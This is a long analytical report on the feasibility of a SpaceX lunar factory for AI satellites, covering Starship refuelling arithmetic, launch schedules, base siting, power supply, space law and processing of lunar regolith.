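Unloading is awkward for the same reason. On the crewed lander, the elevator sits about 35 meters above the ground, and NASA lists a jammed elevator among its top risks because astronauts would have no other way back in. A freight ship with a similar layout would have to lower 100 tons of machinery from that height. The Moon's weaker gravity helps, since a ten-ton furnace would weigh as much there as 1.7 tons does on Earth. A jam on a freight ship wouldn't endanger anyone, but it would delay the cargo until a person or robot fixed it.

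### Why the ship has to refill

The rocket equation gives the speed change a ship can make:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, about 3.7 km/s for Starship's vacuum engines, and m₀ and m₁ are the ship's masses before and after the burn. SpaceX has not published the empty mass of a cargo lander, so we assume 120 tons.

A ship that arrives in low Earth orbit with 100 tons of freight might have 20 tons of propellant left. Burning it would reduce the ship's mass from 240 tons to 220 and change its speed by about 0.3 km/s (3.7 × ln(240 / 220)). Landing on the Moon takes 6.0 km/s, in legs of 3.2, 0.9 and 1.9. Even if the ship carried another 100 tons of propellant instead of the freight, it could manage only about 2.6 km/s, too little for the first leg.

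To land 100 tons of cargo, the ship has to leave Earth orbit with e^(6.0 / 3.7), or about 5.06, times its landed mass. The landed mass is 220 tons including the cargo, so the starting mass is about 1,113 tons, of which 893 are propellant. Delivering that propellant takes nine tanker flights at 100 tons each.

This calculation assumes the ship stays on the Moon permanently. To return, it would have to land with another 136 tons of propellant for the trip home, and carrying that to the surface would take still more propellant. The total would be about 1,580 tons, which would require 16 tankers and nearly fill the current ship's tanks, yet leave almost nothing for the landing on Earth. Leaving the ship on the Moon therefore avoids seven tanker flights per delivery, and the ship needs no heat shield or flaps.

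A base that made its own oxygen could change that choice. Oxygen is nearly four-fifths of the propellant by mass, so a ship would need to bring only about 30 tons of methane for the trip home. By the same arithmetic, the round trip would then take 11 tankers.

### How many tankers, and how much freight

Published estimates of the number of tankers vary more than fivefold. In August 2021 Musk posted that a lunar Starship would need eight at most, and perhaps only four. He assumed that each tanker would deliver 150 tons, 50% more than the current version's rated payload. In 2023 the NASA official Lakiesha Hawkins put the number of launches in the high teens. Spaceflight Now gives 10 to 20 tankers, and Startmag's *The Artemis program is delayed* cites the inspector general's review for a figure of one depot and more than ten tankers. Werner (2026), *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times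 In Space*, gives the highest recent count, 22 refuelings.

Even NASA may not know how many Starship launches are needed. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, reports that the number is unsettled and that the crewed lander would refuel in two separate orbits. The second orbit is presumably higher, so that the lander can leave for the Moon with part of the climb already done. Tankers would burn some of their own cargo to reach that orbit, which could explain some of the higher launch estimates.

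All these estimates are for NASA's lander, which has to carry its crew back up to lunar orbit. A one-way freight ship does not have to take off again, so the lower half of the range is probably a better guide for Musk's factory.

Evaporation could increase the number of tanker flights needed, and the size of the increase depends heavily on how often they fly. Spaceflight Now notes that SpaceX has not disclosed its method for limiting the losses. If the depot lost 1 percent of its contents a day, SpaceX would need 14 flights to collect 893 tons at a rate of one tanker a week, but only 10 at one a day.

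Estimates of how much freight each lander would carry differ even more. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Starship Development Accelerates Toward Lunar Missions* reports SpaceX's figure of up to 220,000 pounds, or about 100 tons, for cargo versions of the ship. NASA said in 2024 that it expected cargo landers from its two lander companies to deliver 12 to 15 tons. NASA was describing what it wanted delivered, so its figure doesn't contradict SpaceX's, but it does mean that no customer has yet asked for a 100-ton delivery.

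Flying with a light load would be inefficient because the ship itself is so heavy. Cutting the freight from 100 tons to 15 would only reduce the number of tankers from nine to six.

### Launches for a first factory

SpaceX has not said how much a first factory would weigh. If it weighed 10,000 tons, about as much as the Eiffel Tower, delivering it at 100 tons per landing would take 100 landings. Each landing would require one launch for the lander, plus launches for its tankers. The table, which leaves out the depots, compares the totals with the roughly 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have cleared, by Canales's count, and with the 10,000 a year that SpaceX needs for its 100-gigawatt stage in Earth orbit.

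| Tankers per landing | Total launches | Time at 145 launches a year | Time at 10,000 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,000 | 7 years | 5 weeks |
| 15 | 1,600 | 11 years | 8 weeks |
| 22 | 2,300 | 16 years | 12 weeks |

As the last two columns show, delivering the freight depends heavily on the launch rate SpaceX reaches in the stage before it. If SpaceX gets to 10,000 launches a year for its Earth-built satellites, it can deliver a factory in a season. If Starship levels off at a few hundred flights a year, the same delivery would take up most of the fleet for years, leaving little for Starlink, NASA or the AI satellites. At NASA's 15 tons per landing, the delivery would take about 4,700 launches in total.

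Even in the table's best case, SpaceX has to launch about ten tons for every ton that reaches the lunar surface, and that ratio applies to every chip and spare part the factory imports later. SpaceX would also have to build 100 ships that would not return. They would leave 12,000 tons of hardware on the Moon, more than the factory itself weighs. Much of it would be steel, which a base short of metal and storage tanks could surely use.

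### Where Starship stands

SpaceX had launched Starship 15 times by early December 2026. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, SpaceX lost three ships in flight tests in 2025 and a fourth on the ground when a nitrogen tank failed. Two good suborbital flights followed in August and October of that year. The current version, V3, first flew in May 2026 and reached orbit on its third flight, in September.

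Flight 15 lifted off on November 13 and released 26 Starlink satellites, as many as the September flight, but stayed up for 22.5 hours instead of three. The next day the ship restarted an engine to leave orbit and descended over the Gulf of Mexico. The launch tower's arms then caught it, the first time a ship had been caught, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). Boyle (2026) reports in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* that SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster but sent it into the Gulf after a fuel-system alarm.

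Reuse is still at an early stage. SpaceX has caught three boosters, all of the first version, and flown two of them again, as Dinner notes in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026). It has not yet caught a V3 booster or flown any ship to orbit twice. V3's full payload capacity is also unproven. If the new Starlinks weigh about two tons each, as seems likely, 26 of them weigh about half of the 100 tons that V3 should lift. SpaceX may just be cautious on test flights, but if each tanker delivered only 50 tons, the nine flights would become 18.

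SpaceX aims to launch Starship's Flight 16 on December 16 at the earliest. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* that this would be 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap between Starship flights so far.

Nobody has yet refueled one Starship from another. Refueling in orbit dates back at least to 1978, when the Soviet cargo ship Progress 1 brought the Salyut 6 space station about a ton of propellant and oxygen, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). But that was conventional propellant, which doesn't need to stay as cold as Starship's. SpaceX has moved several tons of liquid oxygen between tanks inside a single Starship, which tested some of the plumbing but not docking.

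For the full test, SpaceX will leave one ship in orbit to measure how much propellant boils off, then launch a second to dock with it and transfer propellant, according to the blog Behind the Black. SpaceX first planned the transfer for March 2025 and later delayed it by 12 months, according to isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. In July 2026, GAO still listed it for 2026. Flight 16 is expected in mid-December and will carry another 26 Starlinks, according to 林 (2026), *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*. The transfer test will therefore almost certainly slip into 2027.

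### The Artemis lander

NASA is paying for the first Starship that would attempt most of these steps, as part of Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX won the contract for the first lander in 2021. NASA later hired Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, to build a second lander.

NASA once planned for its Artemis III mission to land astronauts on the Moon from a Starship in June 2027. SpaceX privately told NASA in the fall of 2025 that it could not meet that date, The Journal of Space Commerce reports. In February 2026 NASA's independent safety panel warned that the mission attempted too many things for the first time. Two days later NASA announced a new plan. Artemis III, now planned for late 2027, will stay in Earth orbit, where Orion, NASA's crew capsule, will practice docking with prototypes of one or both landers. Starlust's *Moon landers for Artemis III* reports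 that SpaceX will use an ordinary Starship from its production line, so the mission should reveal little about landing.

The first landing is now planned for Artemis IV in 2028. NASA will not choose between the companies' landers until tests show which is the obvious pick, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket exploded on the launch pad during a test in May 2026.

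Each company has to land its ship without a crew before it can land astronauts. GAO found that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for the uncrewed landing and for the refueling test that has to come first. The uncrewed test ships will be lighter than the crewed lander and need fewer tankers, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. The first full refueling campaign, the part of Artemis most relevant to heavy freight, may therefore take place on a mission with astronauts. With all this still to do, a crewed Starship landing in 2028 looks unlikely.

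### Can reuse make this routine?

SpaceX's answer to these numbers is that launches will become cheap and frequent. Tanker flights are the simplest job for a Starship because each one carries the same cargo to the same orbit and comes straight back, so a few ships could make most of the flights. If SpaceX spread the 1,000 launches over five years, it would need 180 tanker flights a year, which 15 ships could provide by flying once a month each. SpaceX hopes to fly each booster far more often than that, several times a day.

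SpaceX has also developed a partly reusable rocket before. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, and in 2025 it launched Falcon 9 about 165 times, mostly on used boosters.

Skeptics focus on refueling. GAO calls SpaceX's progress on it a top risk for the lander program. SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NASA's safety panel urged a review of the whole mission design because of the refueling demands. The more tanker flights a campaign needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If 98 percent of tanker flights succeeded, SpaceX would lose at least one tanker in about one in six campaigns of nine flights, and in more than one in three campaigns of 22. Over 1,000 launches it would lose about 20 Starships, and each loss could ground the fleet during an investigation.

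These objections matter more for Artemis than for the factory, because NASA has a date to meet and a crew to protect, while a freight operation can wait and replace a lost tanker. Nothing in the physics suggests that refueling can't work, and the catch in November removed one of the larger doubts about reusing the ship. The planned pace is less plausible. Falcon 9 took ten years to go from its first recovered booster to 165 launches a year, and SpaceX discards the rocket's upper stage on every flight. If Starship took as long from its first booster catch, in October 2024, it would reach a similar rate around 2034 and need about six more years to deliver the factory.

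## The base, its power supply and its legal standing

Once Starship has landed the machinery, people or robots have to unload it, connect it to power, keep it from freezing and fix it when it breaks. The base also needs landing pads, a link to Earth and shelter for anyone who stays. SpaceX has said little about any of this. Musk has not named a site, a power source for the early years or a crew size in his statements, including the February ones that SpacePolicyOnline prints. NASA has a much more detailed plan for a far smaller base, so its figures are the best guide to what such a site involves.

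### A polar ridge or an equatorial plain

A lunar day lasts 29.5 Earth days, so most of the Moon gets about two weeks of sunlight and then about two weeks (354 hours) of darkness. Near the equator, the ground heats to about 120 °C at noon and cools to about −175 °C before dawn.

At the Moon's poles, the Sun never climbs more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon. Some high ridges get sunlight for more than 80 percent of the year, and their longest nights last days instead of weeks. Sunlight never reaches the floors of the deepest craters nearby, and NASA's *Moon Base* (2026) lists temperatures there as low as −203 °C. Those craters hold ice, though nobody knows how much. When NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one in 2009, water made up about 6 percent of the material thrown up. A crew could drink the water or split it into hydrogen and oxygen. The base would still need carbon to make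 Starship's methane, and carbon is scarce on the Moon.

NASA chose the south pole for its own base, but the low Sun makes building there awkward. A tower 10 meters tall casts a shadow about 380 meters long, and NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) tells planners to allow for the shadows of the base's own structures. Solar panels have to stand upright and turn to follow the Sun around the horizon. When the Sun is on the horizon, the front row shades every row behind it, so the power a ridge can supply depends on its length and the height of the panels. At the 250 watts per square meter reported for the AI1 satellite, a kilometer of panels 20 meters tall would produce 5 megawatts, but the best ridges are few and short.

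An equatorial plain has no ice, but it has flat ground to land on and almost unlimited room. Its dark volcanic soil also contains more titanium and iron, while the bright highland soil around the south pole contains more aluminum. A ridge therefore looks better for a first outpost, and a plain looks better for industry on Musk's scale. The two sites are about 2,700 kilometers apart, so SpaceX could not simply extend one into the other.

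### Dust, radiation and robots

Lunar dust is sharp because no wind or water has worn it smooth. It also carries an electric charge, so it clings to whatever it touches. During the Apollo landings it scratched visors, wore through layers of the astronauts' suits and clogged the suits' seals. At a factory it would get into bearings and connectors, block light from the solar panels and make the radiators run hotter.

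Rocket exhaust makes the problem worse, because the Moon has no air to slow the grains it throws out. Apollo 12 landed about 160 meters from a robotic probe, Surveyor 3, and sandblasted it. A loaded Starship would touch down with more than ten times the mass of an Apollo lander, so the base would need hard landing pads, protective banks of soil and a good distance between the pads and the factory.

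Radiation is more of a problem for people than for machines. China's Chang'e-4 lander measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day on the surface, and NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts in a career. Someone without shielding would reach that limit in about 14 months, and a severe solar storm could make it sooner. Two or three meters of regolith over the living quarters would solve most of the problem, but it would do little for a crew working outside all day.

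Musk told investors in August, as Kovac reports, that a factory staffed largely by robots "sounds like super sci-fi right now." Some of this automation already exists on Earth. Driverless trucks haul ore in Australian mines, and the Japanese company Fanuc has run robot assembly lines for weeks at a time with nobody in the building. But in both cases, technicians are nearby when something breaks.

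Robots have done much less on the Moon. They have driven, drilled and scooped up samples, but none has unloaded a heavy lander, built a landing pad or repaired another machine there. For the first phase of its base, NASA wants robots to unload and handle 10 kilograms of cargo, prepare a patch of ground, and plug in and unplug cables by remote control. These targets are a fair measure of where the field stands in 2026. A single furnace for Musk's factory might weigh 10,000 kilograms.

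Operators on Earth could help the robots remotely. Radio signals take 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator would see the result of a command about 2.6 seconds after sending it. That delay is too long for catching a falling tool but fine for most repairs. If the site carried out 10,000 tasks a day and the robots completed 99 percent of them unaided, people would have 100 failures a day to sort out, which a control room in Texas could probably handle. At the pole, Earth drops below the horizon for about half of each month, so the operators would need relay satellites.

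AI is improving quickly enough that the robots' judgment may not be the main limit by the time SpaceX can land heavy freight. Wear is harder to avoid, because a robot with a seized joint needs a spare part and a working robot to fit it, and at first every spare part has to come from Earth. The most likely arrangement is perhaps a base much smaller than a city, with a small repair crew living under the soil, robots working outside and most of the staff on Earth.

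### Power through the night

Suppose the base needs one megawatt around the clock, about as much as the processors of eight AI1 satellites use on average. On an equatorial plain, the base would have to store 354 megawatt-hours to last the night. A good lithium-ion battery pack holds about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the batteries would weigh about 1,770 tons. By day, the solar panels would have to produce about 2.1 megawatts to supply the base and recharge the batteries, which would take about 8,400 square meters of panels that track the Sun. The panels would weigh a few dozen tons, far less than the batteries.

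A base on a polar ridge would need less energy storage. NASA wants a first power system of 5 kilowatts that can survive at least 120 hours of darkness. If the longest night on a good ridge lasts about that long, supplying a megawatt through it would take 600 tons of batteries.

Nuclear reactors would be lighter. A reactor works equally well in the dark because its heat comes from splitting uranium. An engine turns part of that heat into electricity, and a radiator sheds the rest. In 2022 NASA asked three industry teams to design a 40-kilowatt reactor weighing less than six tons, and twenty-five of those would supply a megawatt.

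| Source of one continuous megawatt | What sets the size | Approximate mass | Landings at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, equator | 354 hours of storage | 1,800 tons | 18 |
| Solar with batteries, polar ridge | 120 hours of storage | 600 tons | 6 |
| Reactors of the 2022 design | 25 units of 40 kilowatts | 150 tons | 2 |

The table leaves out panels and cables. Fuel cells could replace the batteries. The base would split water into hydrogen and oxygen during the day and recombine them at night to make electricity. Supplying one megawatt through the night at the equator would take about 160 tons of the two gases, plus tanks that could easily weigh more than the gas. The process wastes about half the energy, so the base would need more panels. However, most of the gas by mass is oxygen, which the factory could extract from regolith.

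Nobody has built the reactors yet. The most powerful reactors flown in space so far were Soviet units of the 1980s that produced about 5 kilowatts. On November 23, 2026, NASA asked companies for proposals to develop Lunar Reactor-1, which is to produce 20 kilowatts for at least five years and be ready for launch by 2030, according to Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026). Twenty kilowatts is about what 16 American homes use, and 50 such reactors would produce a megawatt. EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026) adds that the reactor must get through the full lunar night of 14.75 days, or 354 hours. NASA will start with a test unit that has an electric heater in place of a nuclear core, and has set aside 18 months for hardware testing.

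That schedule leaves little slack. Proposals are due on December 21, so the testing could easily run into the second half of 2028. NASA has also lowered its target. Payload's *NASA Wants To Hit the Accelerator On Lunar Atomics* described a 2025 plan for a 100-kilowatt reactor on the Moon by 2030. The White House's April 2026 initiative calls for at least 20 kilowatts by the same year, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Aims To Launch Lunar Fission Reactor By 2030* (2026). NASA first wants to launch a 20-kilowatt reactor toward Mars in late 2028, aboard a spacecraft called SR-1 Freedom, and learn from how it runs. Even one megawatt of nuclear power is some way off on NASA's schedule. American Nuclear Society's *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028* quotes a NASA official who expects reactors of "hundreds of kilowatts to megawatt-class" in the 2030s.

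The factory would need much more than that. Aluminum smelters on Earth use about 14 megawatt-hours per ton of metal, and launching a ton from the Moon takes at least 0.8 megawatt-hours. At 100 kilowatts of compute per ton, satellites with a gigawatt of compute would weigh 10,000 tons. Making and launching that much every year would take about 17 megawatts of continuous power, the output of 850 of NASA's planned reactors, even if the satellites were made entirely of aluminum. Solar cells take far more energy to make, so the real figure is probably several times higher.

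Storing that much power in batteries looks impractical. Batteries that could supply 17 megawatts through an equatorial night would weigh 30,000 tons, three times the weight of the 10,000-ton factory assumed in the freight estimate. Reactors of the 2022 design would weigh about 2,550 tons. SpaceX could instead shut the factory down at night and store only enough power to keep the machines warm. It would then need twice as much machinery for the same output, and letting the furnaces cool during each two-week night can damage them.

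Supplying power gets easier as the factory grows. By the same arithmetic, a factory making satellites with a total of one terawatt of compute each year would need 17 gigawatts. If it ran only by day, about 135 square kilometers of panels that track the Sun could supply this. The satellites would need about 5,000 square kilometers of panels a year, so the factory could make enough for itself in ten days. Even if it used ten times as much energy, it would need only 100 days. Power is therefore mainly a problem at the start, when SpaceX has to bring equipment from Earth to generate the first tens of megawatts. It has not said how it will do this.

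### What NASA is paying for

NASA announced its Moon Base program on March 24, 2026. NASA plans to test landers, robots and power systems first, then install shared infrastructure, and finally keep astronauts at the Moon's south pole continuously. The date comes from NASA's program page and the plan from its user's guide.

| Phase | Dates | Launches | Landings | Payload landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
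| 1: access and experiments | To 2029 | 25 | 21 | About 4 tons |
| 2: first infrastructure | 2029–2032 | 27 | 24 | About 60 tons |
| 3: permanent outpost | From 2032 | 29 | 28 | About 150 tons |

NASA's program would land about 214 tons, roughly 2 percent of the mass of the 10,000-ton factory. Three fully loaded Starships could carry all of it. NASA has spread the freight over 73 landings because it wants many small deliveries from several companies, using robotic landers that carry five tons and later eight. Astronomy's *How NASA plans to build a Moon Base* puts the proposed cost at $30 billion, which covers much more than freight.

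Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon isn't ludicrous, and cited NASA's plan for a permanent base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. That plan makes a lunar outpost more believable, but it is much weaker support for a factory, since a 20-kilowatt reactor could power the smelting of only about 12 tons of aluminum a year.

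NASA ordered rovers and landers in May. In June it awarded about $600 million for more robotic landers, as part of a plan to send ten a year from 2027, according to *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts, May Send Mars Rover Engineering Model*. That rate is ambitious for this industry. *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* reports that the landers Intuitive Machines sent in 2024 and 2025 both tipped over.

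On November 7 NASA chose the companies that may compete for the next round of deliveries. Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026) lists SpaceX, Blue Origin, two big defense contractors (Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman) and four smaller companies (Intuitive Machines, Firefly Aerospace, Voyager Technologies and iSpace US). They will bid for individual missions worth up to a combined $10 billion over the next decade. In March NASA had planned to cap the program at $6 billion.

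SpaceX's place on that list lets it compete for NASA orders but does not include one. All eight companies share the $10 billion ceiling, and NASA had spent none of the money three days after the awards, according to *NASA Says Bezos' Blue Origin Can Compete For Up to $10 Billion* (Tiarsmith, 2026). SpaceX could win a good part of it or nothing, and whatever it won would pay for carrying NASA's equipment to NASA's base, not for a factory.

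Some of the other awards that day were firmer. Osmonbekov reports that Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology won a combined $1.3 billion for separate tasks, including drone surveys and ways of moving cargo between the Moon and Earth. NASA picked SpaceX to launch satellites on a Starship in 2028 to test communications for lunar crews. NASA is also buying parts for a small communications and solar tower, including hardware that transmits power wirelessly. Musk's factory could use all of this technology, but at thousands of times the size.

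### China's plans

China intends to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. It also plans to build a base, the International Lunar Research Station, with Russia and several smaller partners. The partners aim to finish a basic version near the south pole by 2035 and expand it later. China plans to send a robotic mission, Chang'e-8, before 2035 to try making bricks from lunar soil. Russia plans to supply a nuclear power station for the base by about 2036.

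China is planning a research station, and nothing it has published suggests a factory on the scale Musk describes. The station matters to SpaceX because China wants the same kind of site. If American and Chinese crews both arrive at the lunar south pole in the 2030s, they will choose from the same few ridges, and whoever builds first may block the other's sunlight.

### Who may mine the Moon

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China and Russia. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them. SpaceX would therefore need U.S. authorization for its work on the Moon, and the United States would be responsible if that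 work broke the treaty.

American regulators don't have an obvious process for such a base. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews what a rocket carries before it licenses a launch, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio links. Neither agency was set up to supervise a mine and a factory that might run for decades.

The treaty does not mention mining. In 2015 Congress passed a law that entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space, as long as they respect the country's treaty obligations. The same law disclaims any American sovereignty over the Moon. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

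Supporters of these laws compare the Moon to the high seas, where a crew can own the fish it catches without owning the ocean. They also have some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union both treated the rocks they brought back as their own, and about 0.2 grams of the Soviet samples sold at auction in 1993. Critics answer that "any other means" is broad enough to cover private claims made under a national law. They add that a mined-out site, unlike a fish population, does not recover, and that Article I requires countries to use space for the benefit of all. The 1979 Moon Agreement would put mining under international control, but fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and none of the three big spacefaring powers has.

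The United States has promoted its own reading through the Artemis Accords, a set of nonbinding principles it launched in 2020. More than 60 countries have signed them, but China and Russia have not. Under the Accords, extracting resources does not in itself count as appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a site where others should give notice and coordinate before entering. The country running the site has to announce the zone, keep it to a reasonable size and end it when the work ends.

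The American position is easy to defend for a small mine. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and a pilot plant might process a few thousand tons without disturbing anyone. Satellites for a terawatt of compute a year would weigh ten million tons. Even if every ton of soil became a ton of satellite, digging three meters deep would strip about two square kilometers a year, and realistic waste would make the area several times larger. That is a tiny fraction of the Moon's 38 million square kilometers, so using up the soil is not a serious objection.

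A launcher track and its power plant would stay in one place for decades, and everyone else would have to keep clear of them. The safety zone around them would be officially temporary but would last in practice, making it hard to distinguish from the "use or occupation" that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out as a basis for ownership. This would matter more on a polar ridge, where another country might have no comparable site left, than on an equatorial plain, where it could build elsewhere. The self-sustaining city Musk talks about would make the legal question harder still, because somebody would have to decide who may live and build there.

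The treaty lets other countries request consultations if they expect harmful interference. Article XII also opens lunar stations to visits from other treaty members on a reciprocal basis, so China could ask to inspect Moonbase Alpha if it let Americans into its own station. No court could easily order SpaceX to stop. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to recommend principles for space resources, but its recommendations would not be binding. The US government would probably approve a first factory under its own law, and diplomats would have to handle any dispute over a particular ridge.

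## Making satellites from lunar soil

SpaceX told investors in its S-1 that factories on the Moon could make "millions of AI compute satellites," using lunar material for most of the mass and bringing chips and other light parts from Earth. The company has not published a parts list or described how it would refine the soil, so the best evidence comes from the soil's chemistry and from what laboratories have made with simulated lunar soil.

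### What the soil contains

Seven elements make up about 99 percent of regolith by mass. These are typical percentages:

| Element | Dark plains | Bright highlands | Main use to a satellite factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 42 | 45 | Rocket propellant |
| Silicon | 21 | 21 | Solar cells, glass |
| Aluminum | 7 | 14 | Frames, radiators, wire |
| Iron | 13 | 4 | Machinery |
| Calcium | 8 | 11 | Glass |
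| Magnesium | 6 | 4 | Alloys |
| Titanium | 1–5 | 0.3 | Strong, heat-resistant parts |

Lunar soil varies considerably from place to place. *Metal Recovery from Lunar Regolith via Deep Eutectic Solvent Electrolysis* lists ranges of 6.3 to 28 percent for aluminum oxide and 4.7 to 24.5 percent for iron oxide. It gives the regolith's depth as 4 to 5 meters on the plains and 10 to 15 meters in the highlands.

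SpaceX plans to extract aluminum, titanium and silicon, but no single site is rich in all three. Satellites could do without titanium fairly easily, so the highlands, which have about twice as much aluminum as the plains, look like the better source.

Carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen are scarce in lunar soil. Most of them came from the solar wind, and each makes up roughly 100 parts per million or less. A factory would have to process about ten tons of soil for each kilogram of carbon, which rules out plastics, glues, rubber seals and carbon fiber unless the polar ice contains enough carbon. Copper is scarcer, at around ten parts per million, or 100 tons of soil per kilogram. Aluminum can replace it in power cables. An aluminum cable is thicker than a copper one of the same resistance but weighs half as much.

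### From soil to metal

An AI1 satellite might contain about 1.2 tons of parts that a lunar factory could make from aluminum. If the factory recovered 70 percent of the aluminum in highland soil, it would need about 12 tons of soil per satellite. Building satellites with a total of one gigawatt of compute each year would take about 100,000 tons of soil, or 280 tons a day, which would be a small quarry on Earth. Digging three meters deep, the factory would use up a plot about 140 meters square each year.

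An excavator uses its weight to push into the ground, and on the Moon it weighs only a sixth as much as on Earth. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose instead a swarm of machines of about 90 kilograms each that make shallow cuts. Sieves would then remove the rocks, and magnets or electric fields could concentrate the useful minerals. Sorting matters most for iron. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) cites a finding that lunar steelmaking works well only where ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium, exceeds 7.5 percent of the soil.

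Next, the factory has to separate the metals from oxygen. The leading method is molten regolith electrolysis. A reactor melts the soil at 1,600 °C or more and passes a current through it. Oxygen bubbles off at one electrode and metal collects at the other. The weakest bonds break first, so iron comes out before silicon, and silicon before aluminum. *FarView* (2024), a plan for a radio telescope on the Moon's far side, proposes using this method to make the antennas there because it needs no chemicals that Earth would have to keep supplying. It reports that laboratories have already extracted aluminum, silicon, iron and oxygen from simulant, an imitation of lunar soil made on Earth.

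Melting the soil takes much less energy than splitting its oxides. Heating a kilogram of cold soil to about 1,200 °C, near its melting point, takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, by a formula in *The viscosity and processing of molten lunar regolith*. Splitting the oxides takes at least 8.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminum and about 9 per kilogram of silicon. The reactor also has to remove the silicon before it gets to the aluminum. Twelve tons of highland soil contain about 2.5 tons of silicon, but the satellite's solar cells need only about 150 kilograms, so most of the electricity would go into silicon that the factory has little use for.

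The melt also corrodes most containers. *Multiphysics Modeling for Dimensional Analysis of a Self-Heated Molten Regolith Electrolysis Reactor* describes a reactor that avoids this by using the current to heat only the middle, which leaves a shell of solid soil around the melt. The electrodes still have to last for months in the hot part. Gas bubbles also rise more slowly in lunar gravity, so they may cling to an electrode and block the current.

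The largest test with published numbers took place in late 2024. NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Lunar Resources melted 25 kilograms of simulated lunar soil in a vacuum and kept the reaction going for nine hours, according to *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*. The reactor produced an average of 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour, or 0.63 kilograms in all. That was about 6 percent of the oxygen in the sample, and removing it would have freed between half a kilogram and two kilograms of metal. The result is encouraging because the process worked in a vacuum, but a factory supplying a gigawatt of satellites a year would have to remove oxygen more than 50,000 times as fast and keep running for years.

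The factory would produce about 34,000 tons of oxygen a year as a by-product, enough to send about 300 empty Starships back to Earth if they brought their own methane.

A cooler alternative is the FFC-Cambridge process, which chemists developed to extract titanium and tantalum. *Electrolysis in reduced gravitational environments* explains that it keeps the soil solid and draws the oxygen out through a bath of molten salt at about 900 °C. The lower temperature causes much less wear on the equipment. But the salt contains chlorine, which would have to come from Earth, and the factory would still have to separate the mixture of metals the process produces. *Critical Electrochemistry Technologies Applicable in Space Exploration* describes a test on simulated soil from the landing site of China's Chang'e-5 probe. The oxygen ate away the graphite electrode and formed carbon dioxide, so the researchers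 added a second cell to turn the gas back into carbon and oxygen. A lunar factory would need this kind of recycling, because even small losses of carbon or salt would have to be replaced from Earth.

### Solar cells from simulated soil

Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist project is the most complete published demonstration of making solar cells from simulated lunar soil. *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023) describes work since 2021 on the whole process, from simulant to finished cells. A reactor extracts iron, silicon and aluminum at more than 1,600 °C. A second step purifies the silicon to more than 99.999 percent, using concentrated sunlight instead of the usual toxic chemicals. The team then deposits the silicon in thin layers to make cells and draws the aluminum into wire.

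It also makes cover glass from the leftovers. Blue Origin expects the covered cells to last more than a decade on the Moon, where bare cells would last only days.

The purity is an achievement, though manufacturers on Earth generally use silicon at least ten times purer for solar cells. Blue Origin did not disclose the cells' efficiency, their size or the energy needed to make a kilogram of them, so it is unclear whether the process could power a satellite as well as a base.

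NASA has helped pay for the next step. Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure* (2025) reported that the system had passed its critical design review, the point at which engineers consider a design ready to build. The company planned to run the system without human help in a simulated lunar environment in 2026 but does not appear to have announced a result by early December. A successful test would be the first run of a pilot plant, and a production line would still be several stages away.

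Researchers at the University of Potsdam and the Technical University of Berlin avoid purifying silicon by making solar cells with perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. They melted simulated lunar soil into glass and sandwiched a layer of perovskite between two sheets of it. The layer is 500 to 800 nanometers thick, so one kilogram of perovskite material from Earth would cover 400 square meters, according to the University of Potsdam's *Solar cells on Moon glass* (2025). The glass makes up 99 percent of the weight and would come from the Moon. The best cells reached an efficiency of 12.1 percent, and the team thinks 17.5 percent is possible, according to TaiyangNews' *Scientists Propose Solar Manufacturing Using Moon Dust*.

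The team estimates that such cells would yield 22 to 50 watts per gram brought from Earth. At that rate, AI1's 150 kilowatts of solar power would need only 3 to 7 kilograms of imported cell material.

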